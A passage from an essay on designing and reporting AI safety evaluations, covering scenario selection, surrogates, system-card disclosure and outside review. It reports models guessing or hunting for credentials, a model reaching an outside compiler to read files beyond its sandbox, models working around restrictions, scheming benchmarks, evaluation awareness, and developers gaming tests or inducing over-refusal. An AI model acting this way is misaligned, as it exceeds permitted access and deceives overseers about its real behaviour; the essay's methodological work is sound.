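| Same instructions, random examples | 6% | 22% |
| No examples or topics | 7% | 30% |

Guidance clearly helped in mathematics, and the second row suggests that the choice of examples was the reason. On StrategyQA, one of the four guided variants did worse than unguided generation, but that comparison may be unusual. When five other models wrote the questions, unguided generation produced failures only 7% to 15% of the time, compared with 24% to 43% for the guided methods.

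The generator's own answers served as the answer key. Four of the researchers checked 80 generated questions by hand and found that the key was wrong on eight. Gemini 2.5 Flash had given the same wrong answer on five of those eight, so five failures were scored as correct. The key also caused one correct answer to be scored as a failure, though the reasoning behind that answer was flawed. These errors are too few to explain the results in mathematics.

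All of these failures were reasoning errors, not safety violations. Using the method to look for deception would require a surrogate that predicts deception, and the earlier results on conversations rated for safety give little reason to expect that a surrogate based on prompt text could do this. The failure rates also don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the search selects questions the model is likely to fail.

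Because of the first factor in the rule, the search never tests a scenario that the surrogate confidently predicts is safe. Raising β admits more uncertain scenarios, but not those where the surrogate is confident and wrong. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) address this problem in a related method, which looks for the largest region that exceeds a limit with high probability. They add a term for uncertainty to their selection rule and prove that the search keeps exploring even if the initial Gaussian process is wrong. Their guarantee is asymptotic, so it does not bound the number of tests needed to reach a particular pocket.

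### Surrogates that can jump

An evaluator who wants to predict failure rates as well as locate the boundary can use a surrogate model that allows abrupt changes. The main options make different assumptions about where those changes occur.

| Surrogate | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process for the log-odds | The log-odds vary smoothly, though the failure rate may not | True jumps, and rates so close to 0 or 1 that every run gives the same result |
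| Treed Gaussian process | A few cuts, each at one value of one condition, divide the space into smooth pieces | Diagonal or curved boundaries, and pieces with few tests |
| Jump Gaussian process | Near any scenario, a simple boundary separates the tests on its own side from the rest | Places with few tests nearby, or with several boundaries close together |
| Tree-based Bayesian quadrature | The response is roughly constant within each of many boxes | Smooth slopes, which take many boxes to approximate |

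Modelling the log-odds suits steep but continuous rises such as the one Bigelow and colleagues observed, but runs far from the crossing carry little information. On the steep curve used earlier, the failure rate is 0.1% at 145 turns and 10% at 169. Twenty runs without a failure are almost certain at 145 turns and still happen 12% of the time at 169, so a result with no failures gives little information about how near the threshold is. If every run up to 170 turns is safe and every run from 175 turns fails, the best-fitting slope is infinite, and any finite slope in the surrogate comes from its prior assumptions.

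Fitting such a surrogate also requires approximations. When Huang and colleagues used a Gaussian process designed for pass/fail results to estimate averages, its errors on two datasets were 16.5 and 5.2 percentage points. A tuned ordinary Gaussian process, which treats passes and failures as plain numbers, had errors of 2.2 and 1.7 points. They caution that the pass/fail version needs more investigation.

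Treed Gaussian processes fit a separate surrogate in each piece of the parameter space, so a surprising result in long conversations doesn't distort the predictions for short ones. They work well if an agent's behaviour changes at 180 turns regardless of the other conditions. If the critical length falls as the agent gets more tools, the boundary is diagonal, and the tree has to approximate it with a series of steps, each of which needs its own tests. Betti and colleagues note that such methods scale poorly to many conditions and require more computation as the boundaries get more complicated. Jump Gaussian processes avoid these steps by fitting a new local boundary for each prediction, but they need nearby tests on both sides of it.

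Tree-based Bayesian quadrature estimates an average by replacing the Gaussian process with a sum of small decision trees. Each tree divides the scenarios into a few boxes and assigns one value to each box, so the average is easy to compute from the share of use in each box. Suppose an agent passes at 160 turns and fails at 190, all lengths up to 200 turns are equally common, and there is one threshold. The threshold could be anywhere between 160 and 190, so the average failure rate could be anywhere from 5% to 20%. An estimate from many possible trees can reflect that range.

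All four surrogates need at least one test on each side of a jump to locate it. If the evaluator has tested only 80 and 160 turns and seen no failures, none of the surrogates can infer a jump at 180 turns.

### Describing a failure region

**Scenario discovery** describes a failure region by simple parameter ranges, which someone writing a deployment policy can use more easily than a classifier's boundary in ten dimensions. Researchers developed it for planning under deep uncertainty in fields such as climate and water policy. The analyst runs a model in many scenarios and labels those that cross a limit. An algorithm then searches for a box that contains as many of the labelled scenarios as possible and few others. A common algorithm starts with the whole parameter space and repeatedly removes a thin slice from one edge, each time choosing the slice whose removal most raises the share of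 failures in what remains.

Two measures describe the quality of a box. **Coverage** is the share of all failures that are inside it, and **density** is the share of scenarios inside it that are failures. For example, 1,000 tested scenarios might include 100 failures.

| Box | Scenarios inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 150 turns, broad tool access | 120 | 80 | 80% | 67% |
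| Over 170 turns, broad tool access | 60 | 54 | 54% | 90% |

A company that blocks everything in the first box prevents more failures, but a third of what it blocks would have been harmless. Analysts also prefer boxes that restrict few conditions, because these are easier to understand. A box fits a diagonal boundary poorly, and two separate failure regions need two boxes.

Coverage counts only failures that the tests found, so if all 1,000 scenarios miss a second failure region, the coverage of the first box is still 80%. Analysts usually draw their scenarios with a Latin hypercube. In *A dependent sampling approach to Scenario Discovery*, van Droffelaar (2020) argues that this takes an unreasonable number of runs when there are many conditions with wide ranges. She proposes instead a random walk that spends most of its time in regions of interest. In a test with six conditions and narrow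 ranges, a single walk found both regions. With 50 conditions and wide ranges, it found only one because its steps were too short to reach the other. Running several walks from different starting points makes missing a region less likely.

### Evening out the responses

Pilot runs spread evenly over the parameter space often give uneven responses, such as hundreds of scenarios with almost no failures and a handful with many. One option is to run the remaining tests on scenarios with the rarer responses. *Response-balanced sampling relocates rather than improves accuracy in slope-stability surrogates* (Teodoru, Amelio and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on the safety of earth slopes. The response is a factor of safety, which falls below 1 when a slope is unstable, and engineers make most of their decisions about slopes with a factor between 1 and 2.

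Every design began with the same 300 simulations from a Latin hypercube. One design then added 300 more from another Latin hypercube. The response-balanced design used a surrogate to predict the factor of safety for 200,000 candidates and chose 300 that would spread the responses more evenly between 0.5 and 6. The researchers repeated the additions five times and compared the resulting predictions using two kinds of surrogate and two test sets, for four comparisons in all.

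In all four comparisons, the balanced design predicted better for factors between 0.5 and 1 and worse for factors between 1 and 2. In one of them, the typical error fell from about 15% to 10% in the lower range and rose from about 8% to 9% in the upper. Over the two ranges together, the balanced design had no demonstrated gain in any comparison and was clearly worse in one.

The reason is that the rare responses were not the ones that mattered most. The Latin hypercube had put only 11% to 12% of its points within the target range between 0.5 and 1, but 35% to 37% between 1 and 2, already more than the balanced target called for. Evening out the responses therefore took tests away from the range where engineers make decisions. Errors in the surrogate's predictions do not fully explain this. Choosing points by their true responses, from 22,000 completed simulations, still shifted accuracy in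 three of the four comparisons and clearly improved only one of the two kinds of surrogate over the combined range.

An evaluator looking for where a failure rate passes 5% could make the same mistake by collecting equal numbers of scenarios with rates near 10%, 50% and 90%. Counting how many pilot results already lie near 5% would help before choosing more tests. The study did not try rules that target the boundary, such as the straddle rule, so it is not evidence against them. It does cite a 2025 comparison by Su and colleagues, in which adaptive choice showed no systematic advantage over a uniform space-filling design on 16 problems of estimating a distribution.

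### What no finite design can exclude

An evaluator who has run a finite number of tests and seen no failures cannot rule out a small region of failures between the tested scenarios. A second agent that always fails in such a region, but behaves identically to the first in every tested scenario, would have produced the same results. Choosing tests adaptively doesn't help, because the same results would have led to the same next test. Random tests can only limit how large the region is likely to be. Gotovos and colleagues call the attempt to estimate a failure region from few tests, without any assumptions about the response surface, "a hopeless endeavor".

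The number of tests needed to exclude a failure region depends on what the evaluator assumes. If every failure region contains a box that spans at least a fifth of the range of each condition, a regular grid with four values of each condition will hit it. With ten conditions, that grid takes more than a million tests. If failures can only become more likely as conversations get longer and the agent gets more tools, and no other condition matters, enough runs of the most extreme scenario without a failure would cover all the others. As with a proposed Lipschitz constant, tests can refute this assumption but never prove it, so the evaluator has to defend it with other evidence, such as knowledge of how the agent works.

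## How should an AI safety report choose and present its scenarios?

No set of tests can rule out failures in untested scenarios, so how far readers can trust a safety report depends partly on how the AI developer chose the scenarios. Developers publish most of these reports as "system cards", long documents that describe a new model's abilities, tests and known faults. To interpret the failure rates in a card, readers need to know which parameter space the developer sampled, which scenarios it tried and dropped, and how much weight it gave each scenario it kept.

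### What the latest system cards disclose

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. Its main behavioural test is an automated audit. In each session, an investigator model receives one of about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten, and probes the model under test. The investigator can write the system prompt, play the user, invent tools and their results, and go back to try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on several dozen kinds of behaviour. The audit runs about 4,100 sessions on each tested model.

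The descriptions fix only some of the conditions, and the investigator chooses the rest as it goes along, so repeating the audit would require the investigator as well as the list. Anthropic doesn't define a parameter space, but it names seven blind spots, including very long tasks, work alongside other agents, languages other than English, and tasks that are impossible without breaking out of the test environment. These warnings are useful, but a count of scenarios by language and length would show how thin the coverage is.

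Anthropic gives the number of scenario descriptions on its list but not how its staff decided which to write or drop. In some, the investigator has to continue real sessions in which a model had already done something destructive or reckless. That is a good way to study known problems, but it raises the failure rate, as it did when Ruan and colleagues filtered SchemeArena for scenarios that provoked scheming. They report keeping 400 scenarios but not how many they discarded. The published benchmark would look the same whether they discarded 100, which would mean scheming is easy to provoke, or 40,000, which would mean it is rare.

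The audit's scores are plain averages over all sessions, so a topic's weight depends on how many descriptions Anthropic's staff wrote about it. Anthropic acknowledges that this often makes the absolute scores hard to interpret, and recommends using them mainly to compare models. An average over so many topics can also hide a severe problem in one of them. For example, if the judge gives 1 for harmless behaviour and 10 for the worst, a model that scores 10 in all 41 sessions on one topic and 1 in the other 4,059 has an average of 1.09.

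Models can be compared within a card, where they all face the same list of scenarios, but not between cards. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, which summarises the method as of April 2026, Anthropic was using about 1,150 scenario descriptions and 2,300 sessions. A change in the average between April and September could come from the roughly 950 additional scenarios.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, combines scenarios OpenAI designed with scenarios from actual use. One designed test, a honeypot, places a tempting shortcut in difficult hacking exercises to see whether the model takes it. OpenAI also forecasts misbehaviour by simulating deployment, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4, but here it uses internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. This method needs no separate weights, because common kinds of request appear often in the sample.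 But the sample reflects how OpenAI's own staff use the agent, and customers may use it differently. Readers also need to know which conversations the developer filtered out, since a privacy filter could remove the sensitive ones where failures matter most.

### Deciding in advance what counts

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts capability tests by purpose. For biological and chemical weapons, it separates tests that help decide whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" danger level from tests labelled "informational". This protects the reader if the developer sorts the tests before seeing the results, because a developer who sorts them afterwards can label an unwelcome result "informational".

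In its September card, Anthropic reported that a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range associated with its threshold for harmful manipulation on a test of the model's ability to run influence campaigns. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to separate capable models and because the targets of the campaigns were simulated. Both objections are reasonable, but Anthropic could have raised the second before running the test.

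Part of the evidence on biological and chemical threats from the successor model, Mythos 5.2, comes from two exercises, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Each had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second reported that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the model is below the company's higher threshold for such weapons, but asks what result would have put it above. If nobody states that result before the exercise, almost any modest increase can be dismissed as too small to matter.

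Readers also need to know how many of the scenarios the model recognised as tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines how Anthropic measured this in the audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states to look for cases where the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far this changes behaviour, or in which direction.

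A report would be more useful if it gave separate results for transcripts in which the model reacts to being tested and those in which it does not. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of sessions overall, but never in the 43% where it reacts to being tested. Its rate in the remaining sessions is then 3.5%. The reader would know that the overall figure could be too low, although the difference would not prove that recognising a test reduces misbehaviour, because the scenarios a model recognises may differ in other ways.

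### What the European code requires

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Developers who sign it must develop "risk scenarios" describing how each severe risk could lead to harm, and evaluate their models with methods suited to that risk. The evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, be scientifically sound and reproducible, and produce results that are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test environment.

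The choice of scenarios affects the last requirement most, but the code has no rule for choosing them. It doesn't require a developer to define a parameter space, publish a loss, count the discarded scenarios or justify the weights. A developer could meet the requirement with a well-argued case for a handful of scenarios.

The code requires a developer's report to the EU's AI Office to include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This prevents the developer from showing only favourable transcripts, but five samples are far too few to estimate a rate. If a model misbehaves in 10% of the transcripts, there is a 59% chance that five random ones will show no misbehaviour. The samples also come from scenarios that the developer has already chosen, so they can't show how the model behaves in scenarios the evaluation left out. The public may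 see less, because the code requires developers to publish only a summary, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

### Six scenarios and three different reports

Suppose an evaluator has tested an imaginary agent in every scenario of a very small parameter space.

| Scenario | Failure rate | Share of use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 50% |
| B | 2% | 25% |
| C | 5% | 15% |
| D | 30% | 6% |
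| E | 80% | 3% |
| F | 95% | 1% |

The average failure rate in use is 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.06 × 30 + 0.03 × 80 + 0.01 × 95 = 6.4%.

If the report has room for only two scenarios, the best pair depends on what the report is for.

| Aim | Rule | Pair | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the range of behaviour | Smallest covering loss | C with E or F | 0.25 |
| Resemble typical use | Smallest usage-weighted average loss | A and E | 0.032 |
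| Show the greatest danger | Highest failure rates | E and F | n/a |

The covering loss is the largest gap between any scenario's failure rate and the nearest reported one. In both of the best pairs, this gap is D's, because D's rate is 25 points from C's. Reporting A helps keep the average loss low because half of all use is there. For the pair A and E, the average loss is 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.06 × 30 + 0.01 × 15 = 3.2 points. An evaluator who preferred to show a scenario with at least some failures could report B and E instead, which would raise the average loss only to 3.28 points.

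Readers need to know how much use each scenario stands for, because a plain average of the two failure rates doesn't give the true average for any of these pairs. For C and E, the plain average is 42.5%, more than six times the true rate. C is the closest match for A, B and D, so it stands for those three and itself, which make up 96% of use. E stands for the other 4%. The weighted estimate is 0.96 × 5% + 0.04 × 80% = 8%.

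The same calculation for A and E gives 3.2%, half the true rate, although this pair has the smallest average loss. The average loss is an upper limit on the estimate's error, because errors in different scenarios can cancel out. They don't cancel here because B, C and D all fail more often than A, and F fails more often than E. An evaluator who mainly wants to forecast incidents should therefore choose scenarios and weights for that purpose, as Bayesian quadrature does, instead of relying on a pair that is typical of use.

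With more scenarios, the conflict between the aims becomes much smaller.

| Scenarios reported | Smallest covering loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.02 |

Four is a natural place to stop. The best four are B, D, E and F, and the report could present them like this.

| Reported scenario | Stands for | Share of use | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A, B and C | 90% | 2% |
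| D | D | 6% | 30% |
| E | E | 3% | 80% |
| F | F | 1% | 95% |

This table shows the range and the worst case, and its weighted average is 6.95%, close to the true 6.4%. The second column shows which reported scenario represents each of the others. In a parameter space with millions of scenarios, that column would list ranges of conditions, such as "under 150 turns, without email access", and the evaluator would have to check that these ranges describe the groups accurately.

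### A procedure for choosing

A real evaluator doesn't know the responses in advance and has to use runs to estimate them. The evaluator can combine the methods from earlier sections as follows.

1. State the aim of the report, the result that would lead to action, and the parameter space, including any conditions left out.
2. Make pilot runs across the whole parameter space and fit a surrogate.
3. Choose the scenarios to report by a loss declared beforehand, and add any that readers always need.
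4. Run extra tests near suspected thresholds.
5. Draw new scenarios at random to check the surrogate and the table.
6. Run the reported scenarios again and publish the new results.

An evaluator with 6,000 agent runs might run 2,500 pilot scenarios once each, use 1,000 runs near thresholds, run 300 random check scenarios five times each, and keep 1,000 runs for the final table, with 100 for each of its ten scenarios. This division doesn't follow from a theorem, and evaluators could adjust it. One who expects behaviour to change smoothly across scenarios could use fewer runs near thresholds, and one with good results from older models could make fewer pilot runs.

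Running every pilot on older models is risky. Anthropic describes how some of its computer-use training exercises showed the model a login screen without giving it the password, and so rewarded it for guessing. Anthropic had checked the exercises beforehand with older, less capable models, which did not find some of the tricks that the new model found. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. At least some pilot runs should therefore use the model that the report is about.

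One set of pilot runs can support several tables. Han and colleagues point out that planners of clinical trials can reuse their training simulations when they change the list of responses or restrict the parameter space. An evaluator could use the same runs to make separate tables for deception and data loss, or for a customer who gives the agent no internet access. Han and colleagues also suggest leaving out responses that hardly vary, or reporting only their range. If the agent never sends an unauthorised payment in the pilot runs, the report can replace a column of zeros with a sentence that says so and gives the number of runs.

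The last step matters because pilot results are noisy, and a search for bad scenarios tends to pick ones that failed unusually often by chance. Suppose ten scenarios all have a true failure rate of 5%, and the evaluator runs each one 20 times. There is a 54% chance that at least one shows a failure rate of 15% or more. If the evaluator picks that scenario and reports the pilot result, the report will exaggerate the danger. A developer who looks for safe scenarios in the same way would understate it. Fresh runs remove both biases because their results did not affect the choice of scenario.

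The random check scenarios test the claims that support the table. For example, a covering loss of 0.10 implies that every scenario's failure rate is within ten percentage points of a reported one. If the evaluator draws 59 scenarios uniformly, measures them accurately and finds no exceptions, then with 95% confidence the claim is false for at most 5% of the parameter space. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 scenarios.

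With only five runs per scenario, individual failure rates are too uncertain for that test, but the evaluator can still check the surrogate on groups of scenarios. Suppose the surrogate predicts failure rates below 1% for 200 of the 300 check scenarios. Their 1,000 runs should produce fewer than ten failures on average. Forty failures would show that the surrogate is badly wrong, whether they are scattered or come from eight scenarios that fail every time. The evaluator should then add the results to the surrogate's data, choose the table again, and draw new scenarios for the next check, since the surrogate will already have been fitted to the old ones.

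A report should also list the scenarios that the evaluator tested but left out of the table. A supplementary file with the settings and result of every pilot run would let readers apply a different loss or different weights. If some scenarios are too dangerous to publish, the evaluator can still state how many it withheld and why.

### Deployment scenarios and threat scenarios

Deployment scenarios arise from ordinary use, and each has an expected share of that use. In threat scenarios, an adversary chooses the conditions to cause a failure. A report should keep the two in separate tables, because a share of use means little when an adversary picks the conditions, and a worst case found by deliberate search is weak evidence of how the system behaves in ordinary use.

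Monitoring after release can check a deployment forecast. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions to finish a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions inside the company. At a million completions a day, even a rate of 0.01% would mean 100 incidents daily. The monitored completions include test transcripts as well as ordinary work, so the figure is not exactly the rate in ordinary use. A table of deployment scenarios should give a weight for each row, along with the source and date of the usage data.

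A table of threat scenarios should instead describe the attacker's access, skill, number of attempts and available time. In the six-scenario example, an attacker who can reach every scenario will choose F, which has a failure rate of 95%. If F requires access that only vetted customers have, the worst scenario open to the public is E, at 80%. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, for example, is open to everyone and blocks some risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations can get Mythos 5.1, a version with looser safeguards. A failure rate measured on one version doesn't apply to the other, so the definition of a scenario should include the safeguards.

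Threat tests can also have different aims. A test without safeguards measures what the model could do if an attacker got past them or stole the model. A test of the deployed product measures how hard it is to get past the safeguards. An average of the two results would not apply to any attacker.

### Severe but plausible

A search for the worst scenario needs limits, because almost any agent will fail if the conditions are strange enough. Banking supervisors have the same problem with stress tests, in which a bank estimates its losses in an imagined crisis. In *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) warn against relying on hand-picked scenarios, which may omit a plausible crisis that would ruin the bank or include one so unlikely that nobody acts on the result.

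They instead define a region of plausible scenarios and search it for the largest loss. Their measure of plausibility is the Mahalanobis distance,

distance(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

where x lists the values of the conditions, μ lists their averages, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary and how closely they move together. With one condition, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, an unusual combination counts as farther away than a usual one.

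Suppose longer tasks tend to involve more tools, with a correlation of 0.8. A task that is two standard deviations above average in both length and number of tools has a distance of 2.1. A task that is equally long but two standard deviations below average in number of tools has a distance of 6.3, so it is much less plausible, although each value is equally unusual on its own.

This affects how an evaluator should set the conditions that are not the focus of a test. Breuer and colleagues show that a scenario is most plausible when these other conditions take their expected values given the condition under stress. In this example, when a task is two standard deviations longer than average, the expected number of tools is 1.6 standard deviations above average. Using that number gives a distance of 2.0, while leaving the number of tools at its overall average gives 3.3. Both tests use equally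 long tasks, but the first is closer to real long tasks.

They also found that defining the region by its probability makes the worst case depend on how many conditions are included. If the conditions are normally distributed, a region containing 95% of scenarios extends 2.4 standard deviations from the average with two conditions and 4.3 with ten. Adding eight irrelevant conditions would therefore let the search move the two relevant ones much farther from their averages, and the worst case would look more severe for no good reason. Fixing the distance instead of the probability avoids this.

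The Mahalanobis distance doesn't work directly for categories such as an agent's role, and nobody has decades of data on how agents' users behave. A minimum share of use is a simpler limit, but the result in the six-scenario example depends heavily on where the evaluator sets that minimum.

| Minimum share of use | Worst scenario that qualifies | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | F | 95% |
| 2% | E | 80% |
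| 5% | D | 30% |
| 10% | C | 5% |

It would be better to publish all of these rows, because a report that gives only one hides a large judgement. The shares still depend on how finely the evaluator divides the scenarios. If D were split into ten equally used kinds of task, each would have 0.6% of use and fall below every limit in the table, so the evaluator should fix the groups before seeing the failure rates.

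An evaluator should limit threat scenarios by the attacker's effort, not by how plausible they seem from past use. The report could give the worst failure an amateur finds in an hour and the worst an expert team finds in a month.

*Designing Stress Scenarios* (Parlatore and Philippon, 2022) models a regulator that doesn't know how exposed banks are to various risks. The regulator asks banks to report their losses in hypothetical scenarios, then uses the answers to decide what corrective action to order. The best scenarios depend on what the regulator is uncertain about and what it can do afterwards. When Parlatore and Philippon fitted the model to data, the information was more valuable for targeted measures than for broad capital requirements, which make banks hold more of their own money against losses.

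If an agent's developer can only delay the release, it needs to know whether the overall danger is too high, and a few severe scenarios may settle that. If it can also switch off email access or cap the length of tasks, it needs scenarios that separate the effects of email access and task length. Scenarios E and F might show that the agent is dangerous without showing that email access is the cause. A safety report's statement of aims should therefore include the decisions that the results could change.

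### Who should choose the scenarios?

Like a company planning a clinical trial, a developer has a reason to select scenarios that make its product look good. In the six-scenario example, it could report only A and B and truthfully state that they cover 75% of use and have failure rates of 2% or less. But the covering loss of this pair is 0.93, compared with 0.25 for the best pair.

A developer could also exclude E and F from the parameter space because they make up only 4% of use. The best pair would then be B and D, with an apparent covering loss of 0.03, but their loss over the full space would be 0.65. The covering loss can't show that a parameter space makes the chosen scenarios look better than they are, so outsiders should help define that space even if the developer chooses the scenarios within it.

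Outside testers can also bring conditions that the developer had not thought to combine. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its September card, but an external partner had built an environment in which Fable 5.1 could send code to a compiler outside its sandbox, the sealed-off computer where it was supposed to work. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have had access to. The partner later found that the earlier Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity. The partner found the problem because it tested one situation thousands of times. Anthropic's own audit runs each scenario description only about twice, so it would probably have missed the problem even with a description of that exact situation.

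Complete independence has costs. Outsiders usually know less than the developer about how customers use the model, and they may have only days or weeks before release. Dividing the work is probably better than giving all of it to one side:

- The developer supplies usage data and proposes the parameter space.
- An outside body, such as a government institute, adds conditions and fixes the loss and the limits for action.
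- The developer makes the pilot runs, which need the most computing.
- The outside body draws the random check scenarios and runs them itself, or watches the developer do so.

The random draw is the most important step for someone outside the developer to carry out. It needs little expertise, and a developer that doesn't know which scenarios will be drawn has to make the surrogate accurate across all of them. Some of the necessary relationships between developers and outside evaluators already exist. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, both contributed alignment evaluations to OpenAI's September card. The EU code generally requires independent outside evaluation, with exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts.

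Anthropic has also tried using a model as a reviewer, giving Claude Mythos 5 a draft of the alignment section and access to many internal discussions and asking whether the draft left out anything important. The review, which Anthropic published, describes the draft as accurate but has reservations about what it included. The draft reported the compiler incident in detail but covered two related observations only in aggregate, and its list of blind spots did not mention that the evaluations covered some rare but serious behaviours only thinly. Anthropic replied that it needed permission from third parties to describe the two observations, and that no feasible number of tests could characterise behaviours so rare.

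The exercise is worth repeating, since the reviewer could see records that outsiders can't. But Anthropic trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions and controlled which records it saw. Simula's outside review, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, compares that card with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and assesses how transparent and verifiable they are. Such a review can reveal that a developer hasn't explained its choice of scenarios, but outsiders can judge whether the choice was fair only if the developer releases the scenarios it rejected.

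### Secret tests and reproducible results

If a developer knows the scenarios in advance, it can train the model on them. In the six-scenario example, a developer that expected a report on E and F could train the agent to pass the exact test prompts. The reported failure rates would fall from 80% and 95% to zero, but if users word their requests differently, the failure rate in use might stay at 6.4%.

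This can happen without any intention to cheat. After discovering the password-guessing problem, Anthropic tested for it in environments where it had not appeared during training, and every Claude model in the comparison tried to guess or find credentials in every run. Anthropic temporarily removed about half of its computer-use environments from future training, because they rewarded such tricks or left room for them, and added new ones to discourage the behaviour. A responsible developer should do this, but a test that closely resembles the new environments will no longer show how the next model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic will need different tests to find out whether the fix generalises.

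Keeping the scenarios secret prevents developers from training directly on them but makes it hard for others to check the result. It can also make developers too cautious. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) study whether bank regulators should reveal the models they use to calculate losses. They find that revealing the model lets banks game the test, while hiding it can make banks avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing, so some disclosure can be the best policy. Similarly, a developer facing a secret safety test might train its model to refuse any request that looks remotely like a test question, including many harmless ones.

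American bank supervisors have gone back and forth on how much to disclose about their stress tests. The Federal Reserve has long published its annual crisis scenarios but withheld some details of its models, partly out of concern that banks would all copy them and share the same blind spots. In October 2025, it proposed publishing the full models and inviting public comment on the scenarios. Banks had complained that they couldn't understand or challenge results that determined how much capital they needed. AI developers could reasonably make the same complaint about a secret test that delayed a release.

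An evaluator who selects scenarios at random can publish the parameter space, the selection rule and the scoring method, and keep only the draw secret until testing is over. The UK AI Security Institute's 12 conditions can be combined in 7.4 million ways, so a developer could not train on them one by one. It could train the model to behave well across the conditions, but that would be a real improvement. The protection is weaker for the parts of a scenario that don't vary. The institute's study has only 11 environments, and a developer could learn to recognise all of them.

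After the test, the evaluator can release the scenarios and the random seed, the number that generated the draw, so that others can repeat the work. To prove that nobody changed the list, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of it before the test. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and it reveals nothing about the contents if the evaluator first adds some random text to the file. A developer could still prepare ten lists, publish each hash in a different place and reveal only the list with the best results. A public register with one entry per model would prevent this.

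Published scenarios soon lose their value as tests, because developers may train on them and later models may recognise them. An evaluator can therefore keep one set of scenarios secret and unchanged, so that models can be compared, and publish a second set that it replaces after every report. If a new model does much better on the previous round's published scenarios than on fresh ones drawn by the same rule, it has probably learned the published ones.

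Some scenarios should stay secret even after the test because publishing them would help attackers. For example, a scenario might reveal a working method for getting the model's help with a biological weapon. A government institute can hold the full list and confirm that the developer followed the declared procedure. The public report can still give the number of secret scenarios, the kind of attacker they assume and the range of failure rates.
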